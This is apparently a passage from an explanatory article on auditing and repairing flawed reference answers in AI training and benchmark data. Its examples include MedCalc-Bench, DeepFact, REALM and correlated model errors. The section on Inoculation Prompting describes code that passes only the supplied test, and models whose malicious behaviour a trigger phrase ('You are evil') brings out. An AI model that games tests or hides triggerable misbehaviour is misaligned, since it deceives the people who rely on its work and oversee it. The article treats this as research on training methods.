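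In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the existing answer to each of the 1,047 test questions five times, along with the working behind it. The model could search the web for the correct formula. The researchers counted an answer as suspect if at least four checks found a clinically meaningful mistake, and 279 answers (26.6%) met that threshold. In one, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein. In another, the script had counted part of a coma score twice.

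In the second phase, the same model calculated each answer from the notes and the question, without seeing the old answer. It again made five attempts, and the researchers kept a result if at least four agreed or nearly agreed. This produced 887 new answers. Of these, 220 differed from the old answer by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown", because the notes lacked something the calculation needed or the question didn't fit the patient. These 286 answers make up 27.3% of the test set. The remaining 160 questions, probably the hardest, got no new answer.

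Physicians took part only in the third phase, when three of them worked through 50 cases on which the old and new answers disagreed strongly. Each case went to one physician, who saw neither answer. The new answer agreed with the physician's in 37 cases and the old one in 10. The new answers were clearly better, but in about a quarter of these cases they still didn't match the physician's.

When a physician's result exposed a mistake the model made repeatedly, such as misapplying a score's criteria, the researchers also corrected it in similar cases that the physicians never saw. They estimate that about 20% of the old test answers and at most 9% of the new ones were wrong, assuming that every old answer the second phase hadn't flagged was right.

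### What training on the new answers changed

Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the old answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 887 test questions, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. Training on the new answers also gave better results in all nine combinations of training settings the researchers tried.

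The comparison favours the new answers because they also served as the standard in the test. This matters most for the 66 questions whose new answer was "unknown". The old answers always gave a value, so training on them never rewarded a model for saying "unknown". If the first copy got all 66 wrong and the second got them all right, that alone would produce a gap of 7.4 points, which is most of the difference. Learning to say "unknown" is valuable, but it doesn't make a model's calculations more accurate. Testing both copies on answers calculated by physicians would show how much of the gain is real. The experiment also used the answers to grade the models' responses during training, so it doesn't measure the effect of training a model to copy them.

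### Which disagreements are worth an expert's time?

Models are often wrong when they disagree with a reference. To measure how often, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 640 examples from four data sets with yes-or-no labels for whether a text is consistent with its source. Four models judged each example with four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then re-examined every disagreement without seeing either label.

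| Kind of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models' average confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. A developer who can review only a few disputed labels should therefore start with those where the models' confidence is highest. Discussion also raised the two researchers' agreement from 76% of cases to 93%.

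Disagreement among the models themselves can also reveal a fault in the instructions that experts follow. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early version of a labelling guide. If a share p_c of the models chose label c, the disagreement among n models is

D = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c / ln n.

The disagreement score D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose differently. Experts labelled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and a model used these labels and reasons to rewrite the guide. Models that followed the new guide matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guide that experts had revised over six months. Two automatic methods that rewrote the guide without expert help made it worse than the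 early version. For a developer who buys references, correcting an unclear writing guide also prevents the next batch of errors.

### Checking alone, then with evidence

In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code to help human reviewers catch more bugs. Newer methods ask models for evidence as well as criticism.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify claims from AI-written research reports in the specialists' own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and had altered most of these hidden claims to make them false. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

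The researchers then used a procedure called "audit, then score". A model examines each claim, and where it disagrees with the current verdict it submits its own with evidence. An expert compares the two arguments and changes the verdict if the model's is stronger. Only then do the researchers score the model, against the revised verdicts. After three rounds with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The first round went as follows:

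| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The experts usually recognised the better argument, but on 2.8% of the claims they abandoned a correct verdict because of a mistaken model's argument. They corrected none of the claims that both they and the model had initially judged wrongly. Some of the later improvement may also come from seeing the same claims again. Still, the three audits took about half as much of the experts' time in total as the original labelling, because fewer claims needed attention with each audit.

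The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit worked without seeing earlier answers, so those answers couldn't sway them. Huang and colleagues' experts saw the model's evidence, which helped them notice what they had missed. A developer can get both benefits by having the reviewer answer alone before looking at the reference, the model's answer and the evidence for each.

This second look is also the time to decide whether the reference is wrong or contested. Many of the disputed MedCalc-Bench questions asked for a score without specifying a date. The notes covered weeks of treatment, and a patient's score on admission could differ from the score at discharge. Both answers are then defensible, and adding the date to the prompt fixes the question. If informed experts still disagree, the developer has to choose among the targets for contested questions described earlier. The MedCalc-Bench audit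 couldn't identify such cases reliably, because only one physician reviewed each case.

### Correct, replace or drop

The safest way to repair a wrong reference is to replace it with a correction that an expert has approved. When expert review is too expensive, the developer can drop the reference or let a model replace it. Nahum and colleagues compared these two options by training small classifiers on the yes-or-no data. Dropping or flipping the labels that their group of models contradicted with high confidence improved performance by up to 4%. Flipping worked better, probably because it kept more training data. Dropping or flipping randomly chosen labels did not produce this gain.

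Switching the answer works for yes-or-no questions because if "yes" is wrong, the answer must be "no". A written answer has no single opposite, so someone has to write a new one, and a model that writes it introduces its own mistakes and habits of style. Dropping every answer that conflicts with a model's output also removes correct answers that the model couldn't produce. Some faulty items can be kept without writing a full new answer. Ye and colleagues kept the unanswerable questions and changed their answers to "unknown", which turned bad references into examples of when not to answer.

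### Giving less weight to unreliable experts

A developer can also keep every answer but make some count for less in training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a method that learns how reliable each annotator is while it trains the model, without any answers known to be correct. It applies to questions with K fixed options, and assumes that an annotator with reliability β either answers as the model would or guesses. The probability that the annotator gives answer y is then

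β q(y|x) + (1 − β)/K,

where q is the model's own probability. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each answer's influence on the model is multiplied by

β q / [β q + (1 − β)/K].

Suppose a question has four options and an annotator picks one to which the model gives a probability of 0.05. The answer has 64% of its usual influence if the annotator's reliability, β, is 0.9, but only 2% if β is 0.1. The model can therefore learn from a surprising answer when the annotator is reliable, while the same answer from an unreliable annotator has little effect.

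Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They used the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. This selection suits a method that separates good annotators from bad. With one label per comment, REALM raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for training on the majority's label. On another data set, whose trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

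REALM can fail badly when most annotators share an error. Suppose three dentists answer the same questions, each with four options. Two follow an outdated antibiotic rule that affects 10% of the questions, and the third is always right. The simplest explanation of their answers is that the two who always agree are perfect and the third is wrong 10% of the time. REALM would assign each of the first two a reliability of 1 and the third about 0.87. It would also discount her answers most on the questions where she alone is right. A base model that already answered those questions correctly might reverse this result, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

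Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test that situation. REALM still did well in some simulations with one good annotator and two bad ones, but the bad ones made different mistakes. An older statistical method for combining answers did much worse in those simulations. On one set of science questions, it led to 19.4% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for training on all the answers.

REALM can't yet weight written references, because they aren't chosen from a fixed list. A developer might apply it to reviewers' decisions to approve or reject a reference, but its reliability estimates are poor when there are only two options. On one two-option data set, it gave a reliability of 0.28 to an annotator who was right 90% of the time. The largest model in the tests also had only 780 million parameters.

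### References that go out of date

A reference that was correct when reviewed can become wrong when guidance changes. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent doses of morphine to judge the risk of overdose. Ye and colleagues note that older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore equals 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Some states still appear to use the old figure, so a good reference names the guideline it follows.

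Other references fall behind because models improve. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used human corrections to the output of older translation systems at Amazon. A newer model with 120 billion parameters already produced better translations than most of the corrected texts, but the corrections still had better style and punctuation. The researchers selected 24,000 English-to-Hindi examples with these improvements and measured the share of translations that passed all seven of their quality checks. Training the model to copy the corrected texts raised this share by 1.8 points, and standard preference training didn't help.

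Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. The method tends to make both old texts less likely, especially the uncorrected one, while a penalty discourages the model from abandoning its own translations. The model can then learn what the human editor improved without copying the rest. Professional translators found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points, but the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. A developer who knows the one thing old references still do better can therefore keep using them for that purpose.

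### Using answers with a known flaw

Sometimes a developer knows what is wrong with a batch of answers but can't repair or discard them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes adding a request for the flaw to the training prompt. For example, if the answers contain code that passes only the test supplied with the task, the prompt asks for such code. Prompts used after training omit the request. This is meant to teach the model to show the flaw only when asked.

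The idea is consistent with the earlier finding that training a model on insecure code didn't make it hostile when the user had asked for insecure code. Before training, the developer tries several wordings of the request on the model and picks the one that brings out the flaw most strongly. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

This does more to hide a flaw than to remove it. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The models behaved normally by default, but the words "You are evil" easily brought out the bad behaviour, and even an instruction about writing secure code brought it out to some degree.

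A developer could label a batch of old dental reference answers with the instruction "Follow the guidance from before the change," much like labelling answers by school. This might limit the damage from one known, shared error, but both papers tested bad behaviour, which doesn't establish that the method works for honest factual mistakes. It can't help with random errors, because no single instruction describes them.

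### Do audits replace experts' errors with models' errors?

The main objection to all this is that models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three chatbots on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

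Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Nahum and colleagues did find that a larger group of models and prompts detected more errors. These results are compatible, because adding models averages out their individual mistakes but not a misconception they share. The MedCalc-Bench audit had less protection because one model ran both automatic phases. The similar error rates found in the two phases are therefore weak evidence that either phase was right.

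An audit can still be worth doing even if it misses the errors that the models share. Suppose 1,000 references contain 100 random errors and 50 shared ones. If an audit repairs 80 of the random errors and none of the shared ones, the error rate falls from 15% to 7%. The damage may fall by less, because shared errors do more harm than random ones and now make up 71% of the remaining mistakes, up from a third. An audit adds shared errors if the developer lets models overwrite references without review and they replace correct answers with a popular misconception. If that happened to 30 answers in this example, the set would end up with 80 shared errors instead of 50.

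The objection therefore applies more strongly to letting models replace references than to letting them choose what experts review. But if models choose, experts never see the errors that the models don't flag. Nahum and colleagues didn't re-examine labels that the models accepted, and the physicians concentrated on disputed answers.

The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of the references that the models accepted, without telling them what the models concluded. If they find no errors in 100 references, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate among all accepted references is below 3%, because at a rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors only 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). This assumes that the experts can recognise the errors. If the mistake is common in their profession, they have to compare the references with current guidelines or research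 instead of relying on memory.

### What to record with each reference

Most of these repairs depend on information that the text of an answer doesn't contain. A developer can collect it cheaply when the expert writes the reference, and often can't recover it later. For the warfarin answer, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Physician 212, blood specialist; no chatbot used | Finding other answers that may repeat the same mistake |
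| Date | Written in March 2026, reviewed in June | Finding answers that predate a change in the rules |
| Sources consulted | Drug-interaction database, with its version | Checking the claims and whether the model will have the same information |
| Confidence | 98% on the bleeding risk, 80% on the advice about paracetamol | Choosing what to review first |
| Known dissent | One reviewer would allow a short course with a drug to protect the stomach | Separating contested answers from wrong ones |

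A developer needs to check each expert's stated confidence against later audits to learn how reliable it is. Huang and colleagues' specialists reported high confidence while getting about four in ten of the hidden claims wrong.

When someone changes a reference, the record should keep the old version and the reason for the change. Huang and colleagues' test set stores a rationale with every verdict. They plan a new expert review once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, in case repeated audits have gradually fitted the set to the models' tendencies. MedCalc-Bench also has corrected versions, but Ye and colleagues found the accompanying notes too general to show how the answers had changed.

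Dissent is the easiest of these to lose, because a reviewer's objection usually isn't kept once the developer settles on an answer. If the objection was recorded and the guidance on warfarin later changes, the next reviewer can start with the point that was already in doubt.
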